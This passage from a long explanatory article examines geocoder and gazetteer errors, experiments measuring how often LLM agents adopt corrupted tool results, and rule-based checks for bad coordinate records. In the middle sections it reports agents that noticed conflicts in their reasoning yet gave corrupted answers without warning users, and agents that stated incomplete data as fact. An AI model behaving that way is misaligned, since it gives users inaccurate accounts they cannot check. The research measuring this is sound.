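On average, GPT-4.1 did worse with the geocoder and o4-mini did better, but the intervals overlap for both models, so neither difference is firmly established. When Mioduski varied a setting that controls randomness, GPT-4.1's average error from memory was between 31.7 and 34 km, much closer to its result with the geocoder. The comparison for o4-mini also isn't quite fair, because it ran at medium reasoning effort without the tools and at low effort with them.

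The last two columns show that, with the geocoder, both models placed more grants within 5 km and fewer within 25 km. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits a tool that is very accurate when it finds the right creek and misleading when it finds something else.

Mioduski attributes the bad cases to "cascading search bias", in which the first search returns a false match, the agent averages that point with others that are also wrong, and the error stays in the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 used the averaging tool for only about a quarter of the grants and made a single search for at least half. The instructions probably also contributed, because they barred the models from giving coordinates that did not come from a tool and from adding any explanation. A model whose own estimate was better than the geocoder's could not use it or mention a doubt, so the extra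 error is not purely a sign of over-trust.

Mioduski prints the steps of one search in full. It comes from o3, another OpenAI model, which was looking for 400 acres granted in 1703 beside Holloway Swamp and the larger Blackwater Swamp:

1. The model searched for Holloway Swamp in Sussex County. The geocoder found no such swamp and returned a point labelled "Sussex County, VA, USA", which stands for the whole county. In its reasoning, the model treated this as the location of the swamp.
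2. After more searches it suspected that there were two swamps with the same name, and tried Prince George County. Again it got a point for the whole county.
3. It searched for Blackwater Swamp in Prince George County and got a road, Blackwater Drive.
4. It averaged the road and the county and answered 37.166303, −77.240091.

The answer may not be far from the grant. But it has six decimal places, as the instructions required, and a historian who received it could not tell that it was the midpoint between a road and a county. The model could have noticed, because the label was in every tool result. Google's full reply also includes the kind of place it matched and whether the point is only approximate, but the developer's program passed on little more than the coordinates and the address.

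The error was in accepting a county as a match for a swamp, not in Google's record of the county. An older program in the same study made a similar mistake with GeoNames when it matched St Paul's Parish, a colonial church district in central Virginia, to the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km away.

Working from memory, o3 had the lowest average error from a single attempt, 23.4 km. Mioduski could not rule out that o3 had seen the reconstructed map in training, which may partly explain the result. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from April 2025 and are now several generations old. Their results show how a bad match can spread through an agent's work, but not how often this happens with current models.

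### An aid agency's map

A better-designed agent can avoid many bad matches, but it still depends on its gazetteer. Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, built an agent that locates places named in reports on disasters and conflicts. It reads each name in context, searches GeoNames, and selects a record, with a short note on what the place is. It also returns the record's identifier, so someone can later open the record and check it, which was not possible with the bare coordinates in the Virginia study.

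The team compared it with an earlier rule-based program on 969 place names from 47 documents. Of the records the agent selected, 88% were exactly right, against 69% for the older program. The agent also had fewer large errors in every region and income group. The table gives the share of places that each system failed to put within 161 km of the reference location:

| Places in | Agent | Rule-based program |
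|---|---|---|
| Africa | 25% | 34% |
| Asia | 24% | 43% |
| Americas | 6% | 44% |
| Europe | 0% | 58% |
| Low-income countries | 25% | 30% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 21% | 44% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 23% | 42% |
| High-income countries | 7% | 65% |

Cafferata and colleagues point out that the gap between the best and worst income groups fell by about half, from 35 percentage points to 18. The gap between continents hardly changed, at 24 points before and 25 after, but it reversed direction. The old program did worst in Europe and best in Africa, and the agent does the opposite. Low-income countries gained least, with a fall from 30% to 25%, and these are the places where aid agencies most need good locations. (The 0% for Europe means little, since fewer than 2% of the place names in the team's documents were European.)

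The researchers write that their agent "inevitably inherits" the biases of GeoNames. Thin coverage of poorer countries could explain some of the remaining errors, but so could the model's weaker knowledge of those countries or a larger share of small villages in the reports. The test does not separate these causes. The agent's instructions may also turn a gap in the gazetteer into a wrong answer. One line lets the agent mark a place as missing, but another tells it always to give a valid GeoNames identifier and to "get the closest one possible". If a village has no record, the agent may choose a neighbouring village or the whole district, and the identifier does not show that it is a substitute.

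Context did keep some oddities in the data from misleading the agent. The rule-based program placed "central Mediterranean" in Davao, a city in the Philippines, possibly because GeoNames lists "central" among Davao's alternative names. The agent chose the Mediterranean Sea.

This test could not detect wrong coordinates, because the reference answers were also GeoNames records. Two people had chosen them after reviewing what both systems produced. If GeoNames lists a village 200 km from its true position and the agent selects that record, the measured error is zero. The team intends experts to review the highlighted places before anyone uses them, and an expert who knows the area might catch such a mistake.

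### Copies that look like confirmation

An agent that doubts a record may search for other sources that agree with it. For Jolly Dump, it would find a weather forecast, hotel listings, FedEx office listings, and a gazetteer entry with coordinates to six decimals. Wikipedia editors have argued about this kind of evidence too, when someone defends an article because the place has 6,000 search results. According to the essay, many websites take their locations from GNIS automatically, and the people who run them probably don't know the place exists. The 6,000 results may therefore add no evidence beyond the original record.

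The family in Pretoria had the same problem. A careful investigator might have tried a second and a third lookup service before knocking on the door. If those services also took their data from MaxMind, all three would have pointed to the same garden.

In these chains, the coordinates were usually copied at every step, but the notes on where they came from and how exact they were tended to be left out. The copied record therefore looks more certain than the original, and the copies look like separate sources. Even GNIS may not be the original source of a name, because its compilers took some entries from promotional maps, commercial atlases and, in at least one case, a stamp collectors' journal.

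Sometimes a shared mistake reveals copying between sources. According to HuffPost's *Where Did All These Neighborhood Names Come From, Anyway?*, a man named Mullen made a map of Detroit's neighbourhoods in 2003. Google Maps copied his names, other websites copied Google, and his map became the standard one for the city. Mullen had misspelled a few of the names, and the same misspellings appeared on site after site. Without those errors, the sites would have looked like independent sources.

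## How often agents accept wrong tool results

Somebody has to notice a mistake before a case like the garden in Pretoria becomes known, so real cases can't show how often agents accept wrong records. Researchers measure this by deliberately corrupting a tool and counting how many of the planted errors reach the agent's answers.

### A broken calculator

In an early test of this question, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave five language models a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. The models solved 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), with the calculator's output included in the prompt. The researchers introduced errors by changing a digit, the size of the number or its sign, so that a correct answer of 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. Most of these changes cut accuracy drastically, to as much as 47% below the model's best result without a calculator. The models tended to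 copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 coped well with a reversed sign.

With no warning that the calculator might be wrong and no request to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 got 23% of the sums right, GPT-4 76% and Gemini 1.5 84%. The prompt already included the calculator's output and an instruction to refer to it, whereas agents in the later experiments made their own tool calls.

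### Three corrupted tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions, wrote their own queries and got up to five real results each time. Another model had rewritten the results to support a false answer. Some false answers were plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Others were made up, such as "Teslan Fengrave" or the year 54543, and others were correct answers to a different question.
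- **A sub-agent.** This is a second language model to which the agent delegates part of its work, in this case summarising documents that the agent itself never saw. The 45 documents were well-known papers, papers too recent for any of the models to know, and nineteenth-century novels. The researchers either replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one or added a false claim to a correct summary. In one summary, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, used convolution instead of attention.
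- **A code executor.** This tool runs programs that the agent writes. The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems with it, and the researchers altered every number in the output. In the milder version the result was wrong by a factor of up to 2, and in the stronger version by a factor of 2 to about 100. They also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The table shows the average rates for the 14 models. As before, the override rate covers only the cases that the model could answer correctly without the tool.

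| Tool and error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search, made-up answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search, answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent, claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor, factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor, factor of 2 to 100 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

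A language model judged whether the search answers and summaries contained the false content. Three people checked 200 of the search answers and agreed with the model on 98.5% of them. The model missed three of the 31 answers in which they found the false content and had no false positives, so the rates for search may be slightly too low.

### Why the override rate matters more

The models could answer only about 55% of the questions from memory, so much of the 68% for search is not over-trust. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they adopted the plausible false answer on about 80% of the questions they could not answer from memory and 56% of those they could, so memory helped only partly. For instance, all 14 models answered correctly from memory that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a corrupted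 search.

The arithmetic results are harder to excuse because GPT-5.4 nano solved 94% of the problems without the tool. When it used the broken code executor, it gave the corrupted result for 60% of the problems it could solve. The other GPT models did the same for 49% to 59% of the problems they could solve. This over-trust is not inevitable, since some models did much better, including Gemini 3.7 Flash at 7% and Muse Glimmer at 5%.

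In experiments from *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025), tool results corrected a model's low-confidence answers but also overwrote correct, high-confidence ones. Most of the damage occurred when the model already had better grounds for its answer than the tool was likely to provide.

Two features of Yang and colleagues' design probably raised the rates. The prompt for the arithmetic problems told agents to use the code executor. When six models received the same wrong number from the user instead of a tool, the adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. For search results and summaries, the source made little difference.

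The agents also had no accurate source to check against. Every new search returned results rewritten to support the same false answer, and rerunning the code changed the numbers by the same factor. An agent that checked would have found the same wrong answer again, like someone who looks up Jolly Dump on several websites that all copied GNIS. Even a careful person might accept a plausible answer that every search result supports.

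Some agents noticed that something was wrong but still gave the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models gave the corrupted arithmetic result. A conflict appeared in the smaller model's reasoning in 88% of these runs, and the correct value in 73%. For the larger model, the figures were 96% and 64%. Both models rarely warned the user.

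Natural tool errors may lead agents to abandon correct answers less often than planted errors do. *ToolGate* (2026) examined an agent that uses vision tools to answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent was right before it called a tool that gave a wrong result. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This agent could look at the image itself, but an agent with a gazetteer record usually can't look at the village. Natural errors, including many in gazetteers, also often have no bearing on the question, whereas researchers plant errors where they will affect the answer.

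### Which errors get through

Agents adopted less plausible errors less often. In search, the rate fell from 68% for plausible answers to 37% for made-up ones and 13% for answers to a different question. In arithmetic, agents adopted 56% of the milder errors when the sign was still right, but only 15% when it was reversed. A model can often determine the sign of an answer without doing the whole calculation.

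Agents also seem to accept more errors when a rough check is harder. They adopted 13% of the milder errors for addition, 43% for multiplication and 57% for logarithms. They also judged familiar material better than new material. When the sub-agent's summary replaced a true claim with a false one, they repeated the false claim for 24% of the well-known papers and 55% of the papers published after their training.

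How often a fact changes made less difference. Agents adopted plausible errors in 77% of cases where the correct answer changes quickly and in 60% where it never changes. Village locations hardly ever change, so the lower figure is more relevant here. For questions the models could answer from memory, the two rates were almost the same, at 56% and 54%.

Incomplete data can mislead an agent as well. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on tasks with real files and databases, and planted a fault in each of 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, compared with 13 to 15% when the tool denied access. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. The 38% may be too low, because in 84 of the partial-data runs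 the planned cut had no effect.

In 91% of the runs where a call returned incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated that call no more than once. A gazetteer that lists only one church in all of Honduras returns this kind of incomplete data, with no sign that anything is missing.

### Error messages and silent errors

The rates above show what ended up in the answer, while Kraishan measured whether agents reacted to a fault at all. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, and a single tool call went wrong in each faulty run. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth changed the returned value without any message, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 runs, excluding those in which the agent never made the call that would have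 triggered the fault.

A separate language model then read what the agent wrote after the call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem:

| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| A wrong value with no message | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The three faults with error messages had almost identical rates, although they required different responses. Agents missed a silent error in about two out of five runs.

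The last row shows the false alarm rate. Agents reported a problem in about a quarter of the runs where the result was correct, so some of their reactions to silent errors may also have had nothing to do with the error. This makes the 58.8% less reassuring. The model's judgements are fairly reliable but not exact. Kraishan labelled a sample of 92 cases by hand and agreed with the model in 86% of them.

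Silent errors had little apparent effect on the final state of the simulated environment in this experiment. Agents that received them left files, bookings and other settings in the same state as a clean run 60% of the time, while two clean runs of the same task matched 63% of the time. But this measure ignores what the agent tells the user, so it misses errors such as reading a wrong fuel level and repeating it. That omission matters for place lookups, where the agent's report is usually the whole result.

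Silent errors did far more damage in the experiment by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*. They gave nine models 400 tasks with simulated tools, in which agents had to gather information and then act on it, for example by booking a flight. Some faults disappeared if the agent tried again, and others were permanent. The silent ones included impossible values such as a negative number of items in stock. An agent recovered if it retried successfully, switched to another tool or sensibly gave up on an impossible task:

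| Fault | Recovery after an error message | Recovery after a silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears on a second try | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

The average gap was 37 percentage points, even though the prompt in these runs warned agents that tools might fail. It was widest in the cases that should have been easiest to recover from, where one more call would have returned the right value, but agents that don't suspect an error have no reason to make that call.

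### One false result or many

An agent that accepts one wrong result may still correct itself later. This seems to depend mostly on what its tools return next.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared agents that received bad evidence with agents that received none. The agents answered questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. The prompt, the available actions and the limit of eight steps stayed the same, and only the search results differed. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a scale from 0 to 100 (F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one):

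| What the searches returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct pages | 44.8 |
| One wrong page, then correct ones | 39.1 |
| Nothing | 22.3 |
| Wrong pages on related topics throughout | 9.5 |
| Shuffled, off-target passages throughout | 4.7 |

Getting only bad evidence was much worse than getting none, and this was also true for the three other models. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct pages, 52.7 with no pages and 2.8 with shuffled passages. In a small test with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of word problems with correct results, 52% with no results and 14% with wrong results that stayed the same whenever the agent entered the same sum again.

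Over-trust explains only part of the lowest scores. With shuffled passages, GPT-4o used 7.8 of its eight steps on average, so it may often have run out of steps while still searching, without believing anything false. Either outcome is bad for the user. The models are also old by now.

These scores also let us estimate how unreliable a tool can be before an agent would do better without it. Suppose a share q of the questions gets shuffled passages throughout and the rest get correct pages. Qwen2.5-7B then scores (1 − q) × 44.8 + q × 4.7 on average, which stays above its score without the tool, 22.3, until q reaches 56%. For GPT-4o the limit is only 21%, because it answers more questions correctly without the tool and so gains less from it. An agent with a gazetteer is probably well within these limits for most questions, since few records are wrong by enough to matter. But it might not be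 for short distances in Honduras, where 77% of the points had whole-minute coordinates in 2013.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, found agents much more resilient. It used the same kind of question but began with runs in which the agent had already succeeded. The researchers replaced one important tool result with a wrong, irrelevant or missing one, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 such runs with three models, the agent reached the correct answer in 87.5% of those the researchers judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases, depending on the type of error, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78%.

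The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results largely disappears when the conditions match. When only the first of their search results was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B kept 87% of the score it got with correct pages. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but both suggest that one false result does limited damage if correct ones follow. The ICML study also had an easier starting point, because its agents had already shown they could answer each question.

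In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agents reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier result was wrong, so recovery did not mean that they had spotted the error. Later results probably outweighed the false one in those runs, and an agent that stopped after the first lookup would not have seen them. The agents often noticed missing or clearly irrelevant evidence but usually missed wrong evidence that read well.

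### Larger, newer and reasoning models

Larger models usually adopted fewer errors in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but the difference varied by tool. The version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) repeated 23% of the false claims that replaced true ones in summaries, while the 12-billion version repeated 61%. In arithmetic, their rates were almost equal, at 20% and 21%. The larger of OpenAI's two open models adopted slightly more arithmetic errors than the smaller one.

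Zhu and colleagues estimated the effect of model size using six open models. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an 18-percentage-point gain in task completion when the tools worked, but only a 5-point gain in recovery from faults. Six models from different developers are too few for a precise trend. Still, a model that is good at ordinary tasks may not handle bad data well.

Yang and colleagues also tested four of the larger commercial models, on 90 of the search questions and with plausible errors only:

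| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 37% (24–50) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 33% (14–55) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 40% (26–54) |
| Grok 4.6 | 49% | 35% (24–47) |

These rates are lower than the averages of 68% and 56% for the 14 models, but the questions are only a subset and each model had a single attempt. The intervals are too wide to rank the four models, but each replaced at least a third of its correct answers with false ones.

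Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in other recent models. With a standard prompt and working tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. When a tool returned a wrong value just once, they completed only 6% and 7%. A warning in the prompt raised these figures to 28% and 43%.

Recent models also struggle when they are given both sides of a contradiction. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should refuse or ask a question. In one case, a file's own data gave its version as 2024, while a registry listed it as 2025. On pairs with conflicting evidence like this, the models handled both tasks correctly only 28% of the time on average, the lowest score among eight types of problem. The average for pairs that involved a failed tool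 was about 56%. GPT-5.5 scored 30% on conflicting evidence and 76% on failed tools. The best score on conflicting evidence was 40%, by Claude Opus 4.7.

When agents wrongly went ahead in tasks where the problem emerged only along the way, a tool result had already contained the decisive information in 74% of cases. So an agent that gets two different points for El Triángulo from two gazetteers may simply use one of them.

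Newer models are not always better at recognising when not to complete a task. Liu and colleagues found clear gains across generations for Claude and Gemini, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at this while getting better at completing tasks. Models newer than any in these experiments are already available and may do better.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed, but three experiments found that it helped. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors when they reasoned before answering. The smaller model's adoption rate fell from 82% to 63% in search and from 52% to 39% in arithmetic, while the larger model's fell from 76% to 58% and from 38% to 19%. Kaynar and colleagues found that wrong answers stated as fact became 8.3 percentage points more common when they removed step-by-step reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' earlier experiment with the broken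 calculator, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of sums GPT-3.5 got right from 23% to 46%.

Kraishan, however, compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, and the reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered at about the same rate. Much of this may be because Kraishan counted an agent as noticing a fault only if it said so in what it wrote next. A model that spotted the problem in its private reasoning and tried something else without saying so would count as having missed it. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference on its own, and one of the other reasoning models often wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran. The other experiments are better evidence that reasoning helps, because they measured final answers, but it still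 leaves many errors in place.

### What carries over to place lookups

One of these experiments had a similar structure to the clinic example, though it involved no gazetteer. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 problems in which the agent had to look up a literary fact, use a table to convert it to a number and then do a calculation. The models solved more than 98% of the problems when both tools returned correct results. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 20% with search and 26% with a sub-agent. The agents adopted the false fact in about half to two-thirds of the cases, even when they could answer correctly without tools. An agent could use a wrong coordinate to calculate a distance in the same way, and the user would see only the distance.

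Some of the general patterns probably hold for places too. Agents are likely to object to absurd records more often than to plausible ones, and to error messages more often than to wrong coordinates. Many gazetteer faults, such as Florencia's rounded coordinates, are plausible, and an agent would probably accept nearly all such records.

A better test is a longitude with its minus sign missing, which would move El Triángulo from Buenos Aires to the southern Indian Ocean. In arithmetic, agents caught most reversed signs, and a large model would surely answer, if asked, that Argentina has western longitudes. But it might pass the coordinates straight to a calculator without checking what location they give. Any estimate of how often that happens would be a guess.

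The closest parallel to small places that a model knows nothing about is a test in which agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents they knew only through a sub-agent's report. They adopted the report's false answer in 94.7% of cases. The override rate was almost as high, at 91.9%, but it is not very informative here. The models got only 40% of these four-choice questions right without the report, so some of the answers counted as already known were probably lucky guesses. A test on villages could have the same problem if it offers only a few possible answers.

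A wrong gazetteer record does not disappear on a second try, unlike some of the errors in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. An agent that consults only that gazetteer, or others that copied from it, is more like those of Zhang and colleagues' agents that had bad evidence throughout. The high recovery rate in the ICML study applies only if the agent then uses a source that does not share the error, such as a map drawn from satellite images.

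These rates apply only to lookups that return a wrong result, so they also don't measure how often an agent gives wrong answers in everyday use. If one lookup in 50 had an error large enough to matter, and the agent accepted two-thirds of those errors, about 1.3% of its answers would be wrong for this reason. The share would be higher where records are poor and lower where an error of a few kilometres is harmless.

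The size of error that would make an agent reject a result is also unknown. In arithmetic, agents still adopted about a quarter of the results that were wrong by a factor of 2 or more, but this has no obvious equivalent in kilometres. Whether a model detects that a village is 300 km from its true position may depend on how much it has learned about the province.

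## Checking a record without a second source

Many gazetteer faults show up in the record itself, so a developer doesn't have to rely on the model to detect them. The program that passes tool results to the model can test each record first and attach a warning. The least demanding tests need only the two coordinates. Others need a map of borders or a full copy of the gazetteer, and the most demanding takes two calls to a geocoder.

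Many of the ready-made tools come from biology, because the coordinates of museum specimens have much the same faults. *CoordinateCleaner* (Zizka, Silvestro and colleagues, 2019) presents a package of the same name for the programming language R. The team ran it on about 91 million records of flowering plants from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a shared database of where people have found plants and animals, and it flagged 3.6% of them. A flag only means that a record looks unusual, and the team advises checking flagged records before deleting any.

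### Zero, swapped and reversed coordinates

The simplest checks are to treat a point at exactly 0, 0 as a failed search and to reject any latitude beyond 90° or longitude beyond 180°. A record with identical latitude and longitude is also suspect, because the match usually comes from a data-entry error. Among the flowering plants, the test for zeros and the test for equal values each flagged 1.6% of records. These are probably mostly the same records, because 0, 0 also counts as equal. False alarms should be rare, because although the line of equal latitude and longitude crosses Nigeria, Chad and Egypt, few real places have coordinates that match to five decimals.

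To detect swapped latitude and longitude or a missing minus sign, the program also needs the country. According to GBIF's *Occurrence issues and flags*, if a point lies outside the stated country but would fall inside it after a swap or a change of sign, that is presumably the error. GBIF then corrects swapped coordinates and flags the change. An agent that makes such corrections should flag them too, since they are guesses.

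If El Triángulo's longitude lost its minus sign, the point would fall in the Indian Ocean, and this rule would suggest the right correction. But the rule misses errors that leave the point inside the right country. Abuja, the capital of Nigeria, is at about 9.06° north, 7.49° east. If the latitude and longitude were swapped, the point would be about 245 km away but still in Nigeria.

### Points outside the stated country or region

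A program can look up which country and region contain a point and compare them with those named in the record. This catches villages placed in the sea and Californian towns placed in China, and comparing regions would also catch Abuja's swapped coordinates. The check misses any error that leaves the point in the right region.

The main difficulty is false alarms. Singh and Rafiei (2018), in *Strategies for Geographical Scoping and Improving a Gazetteer*, gave 93,274 GeoNames places a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the place along lines of latitude and longitude. They found 67,820 records whose box did not fit inside the box of their parent region. When they checked 100 of these against Wikipedia and Google Maps, only three had the wrong parent. The others were often streams, forests or places near a boundary. At that rate, an agent that rejected every flagged record would throw out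 about 32 good ones for each bad one.

These errors come partly from using rectangles, which also cause the opposite mistake. A rectangle around Honduras, for example, includes San Salvador, the capital of El Salvador. Checking whether a village's point falls inside the region's actual outline should work better, though Singh and Rafiei did not measure this.

Even with accurate outlines, the developer has to choose a margin for coasts and borders. The CoordinateCleaner team allowed one degree, about 111 km, around coastlines, and the sea test flagged only 0.1% of the plants. That margin would also let through the Honduran towns that GeoNames shifted by 5.5 km and the Faroese ones 25 km offshore.

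A test that uses a strict coastline can flag correct records. In *No one-size-fits-all solution to clean GBIF*, Zizka, Antunes Carvalho and colleagues (2020) ran 13 filters on 218,899 records of animals, plants and fungi from the American tropics, using the package's default settings. They classed 4.2% of the records as errors in the strict sense, and about two-thirds of those were hermit crabs that the test placed on land. Hermit crabs often live along the shore, so many of these records were probably correct. For villages, a margin of a kilometre or two seems reasonable, because it covers the usual rounding. *The ECAT dataset*, a collection of tree records from Central Africa, accepted points up to 5 km across a national border.

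They also found that smaller regions make a better test. After running CoordinateCleaner, they checked whether each point lay in the province or district named on the specimen's label, which helped reveal several errors the package had missed. Other errors can be found only by comparing the point with a written description. *Influence of different data cleaning solutions of point-occurrence records* (Führding-Potschkat, Kreft and Ickert-Bond, 2022) gives three examples among records of a North American desert shrub. A language model may have an advantage over fixed rules in such cases, because it can compare a point with what the user wrote, such as "on the coast road".

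These checks may work worst in the regions where gazetteers are also weakest. *The global distribution of known and undiscovered ant biodiversity* found that relying on a single cleaning tool left many inaccuracies, especially outside North America, Europe and Australia.

### Coordinates on whole minutes

The test for whole minutes is to multiply both coordinates by 60 and check that the results are whole numbers, within a tolerance of about 0.001 to allow for cut-off decimals. It is almost never wrong about the rounding. Even in Nicaragua, chance would account for fewer than one of the 544 whole-minute records from 2013.

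The rounded point may be close to the true one, so the agent should keep the record and allow for an error of up to about 1.3 km in Honduras. The allowance shrinks towards the poles because a minute of longitude gets shorter, from 1.85 km at the equator to 0.47 km at 75° north, as Ahlers calculates. The rule misses rounding to other steps, such as a tenth of a degree, and errors with other causes.

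CoordinateCleaner looks for rounding across whole datasets instead, by testing whether the coordinates bunch at regular intervals. It flagged 179 of the 966 plant datasets that were large enough to test. But by default it looks for intervals between 0.1 and 2 degrees. A minute is 0.017 degrees, so with these settings it would probably miss the Honduran grid.

The package can also detect an error that isn't visible in any single record. If someone reads 14°59′ as 14.59°, the point moves by about 44 km. Since minutes only go up to 59, a dataset with this error has too few coordinates with decimals of 0.6 or more. The package flagged 26 of 641 datasets for this pattern. A developer could run both tests once on a country's GeoNames file and store the result for the agent.

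### Shared points and near-duplicates

The next two rules need a copy of the gazetteer, or at least a search for everything near a point.

If a differently named place of the same type has exactly the same coordinates, the agent should not report a distance between the two. The rule is limited to places of the same type because places of different types can share a point harmlessly, as with the Honduran departments that Ahlers found plotted at the same point as the capitals they are named after. This rule detects rounding less reliably than multiplying by 60. In Honduras, only about half as many places shared a point as lay on whole minutes, so the rule would have found at most about half of the places on whole minutes.

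CoordinateCleaner has a related test for points that match the centre of a country or province, which usually means that someone had only a vague description of the location. It flagged 1.8% of the plants. The test could also have caught the Virginia agent's mistake of accepting a whole county as the location of a swamp, if the developer had added a list of county centres.

If two records have the same name and type and lie within 2 km of each other, an agent should count them as one place. For El Remolino, Ahlers considered even the average of the two points acceptable. The rule misses duplicates with different spellings and merges separate hamlets that share a name. It should exclude rivers, since GeoNames sometimes has several records along one river.

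### Feature classes that don't fit

A program can compare a record's feature class with the words in its name. "Windmill", "siding", "ranch" or "pond" in the name of a populated place is a reason to look further. This check would catch Jones Windmill and Fish Pond but miss Susie and Haberman, and it would wrongly flag Little Rock and Grand Rapids if the list included words for other natural features. A language model could probably do this better than a word list.

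The population field is useful mainly when it contains a figure. A record is clearly wrong if it gives a river a population, or a village more people than its province. A blank or a zero means little, because most populated places had no figure in 2013, even in Norway, where only 11% had one, and Germany, where 26% did.

Neither check would catch Florencia, the neighbourhood of Tegucigalpa that GeoNames listed as a separate town, but location can help. The boxes were poor at finding wrong parents, but Singh and Rafiei also used them to find more specific ones. If exactly one other place at a record's own level contained it, they moved the record down a level in the hierarchy. This affected about two million GeoNames records, and 91 of the 100 they checked were correct.

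### The round-trip check

All the rules so far examine a record. A round-trip check examines a geocoder, by converting coordinates to an address and back and measuring how far the result lies from the start. Padilla (2026), in *Wrong yet Confident*, tried it on Google, HERE (another commercial service) and Nominatim. The starting points came from a food-aid programme in and around Bayamón, Puerto Rico, which recorded the location of each delivery in 2020. The procedure was as follows:

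1. Merge deliveries with identical coordinates. This reduced 32,019 deliveries to 24,501 points.
2. Send each point c to the geocoder and ask for the address. If there is none, record "no coverage" and go on to the next point.
3. Send the address back to the same geocoder and get a point c′.
4. Calculate the offset d(c, c′), the distance between the two points along the Earth's surface.
5. Grade the result: up to 50 m is high accuracy, up to 200 m degraded, up to 2 km critical, and anything more a silent failure.

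The percentages for offsets in the table are shares of the points for which that geocoder found an address:

| Geocoder | Points with an address | Median offset | Under 50 m | 50–200 m | 200 m–2 km | Over 2 km | Over 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13,221 (54.0%) | 49.2 m | 50.6% | 29.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 20 points |
| HERE | 19,727 (80.5%) | 13.6 m | 91.2% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 10 points |
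| Nominatim | 18,719 (76.4%) | 12.2 m | 95.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0 points |

None of the failures over 2 km came with an error message. Google's 10.0% is 1,322 points, or 5.4% of all delivery locations. In Google's 20 worst cases, the address had the wrong municipality, and the offset reached 56 km. In HERE's 10 worst cases, the service returned a business or landmark instead of the home, with offsets of up to 107 km.

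Geocoders also return a label for the precision of a match. Google's strongest is "ROOFTOP" and HERE's is "houseNumber", and all 30 errors over 10 km carried one of these. Only 50.6% of Google's "ROOFTOP" results were accurate to within 50 m, the same share as for all its addresses, so the label did not help identify the accurate ones. Results with a strong label therefore still need other checks, although a weak label, such as Google's for an approximate match, is a useful warning.

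The number of failures depends a good deal on the threshold chosen. For Google, 39.4% of offsets fell between 50 m and 2 km, and of the 1,322 above 2 km, only 20 exceeded 10 km. These figures don't really support Padilla's argument that good and bad results form two clearly separate groups, so that any threshold between 50 m and 2 km would work.

A correct address can still have a large offset. Many rural addresses in Puerto Rico refer to a kilometre marker on a highway, and the geocoder returns the marker or the entrance from the road. For four delivery points at one such marker, the median offset was 5.1 km. A driver would still end up in the wrong place, but asking for a different address would not help.

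The check misses small errors. In one case, Google returned an address on the wrong street, but the offset was only 87 m. Nominatim sometimes included part of a neighbour's address, typically with an offset under 100 m. The check also can't be used for places without addresses. All three services failed to find an address for 2,441 of the points, or 10%. The share was 18.4% in rural areas and 1.4% in urban ones.

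Padilla also found a problem with country codes. Developers often restrict a search to one country to avoid places with the same name elsewhere, and Puerto Rico has its own code, PR. With that code, Nominatim found none of the 18,719 addresses, because it lists Puerto Rico under the United States. With the code US, it found 99.8%. An agent that gets an empty result might wrongly conclude that the place does not exist. A check that compares country codes could also reject every Puerto Rican record because of this mismatch.

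### What a round trip can't show

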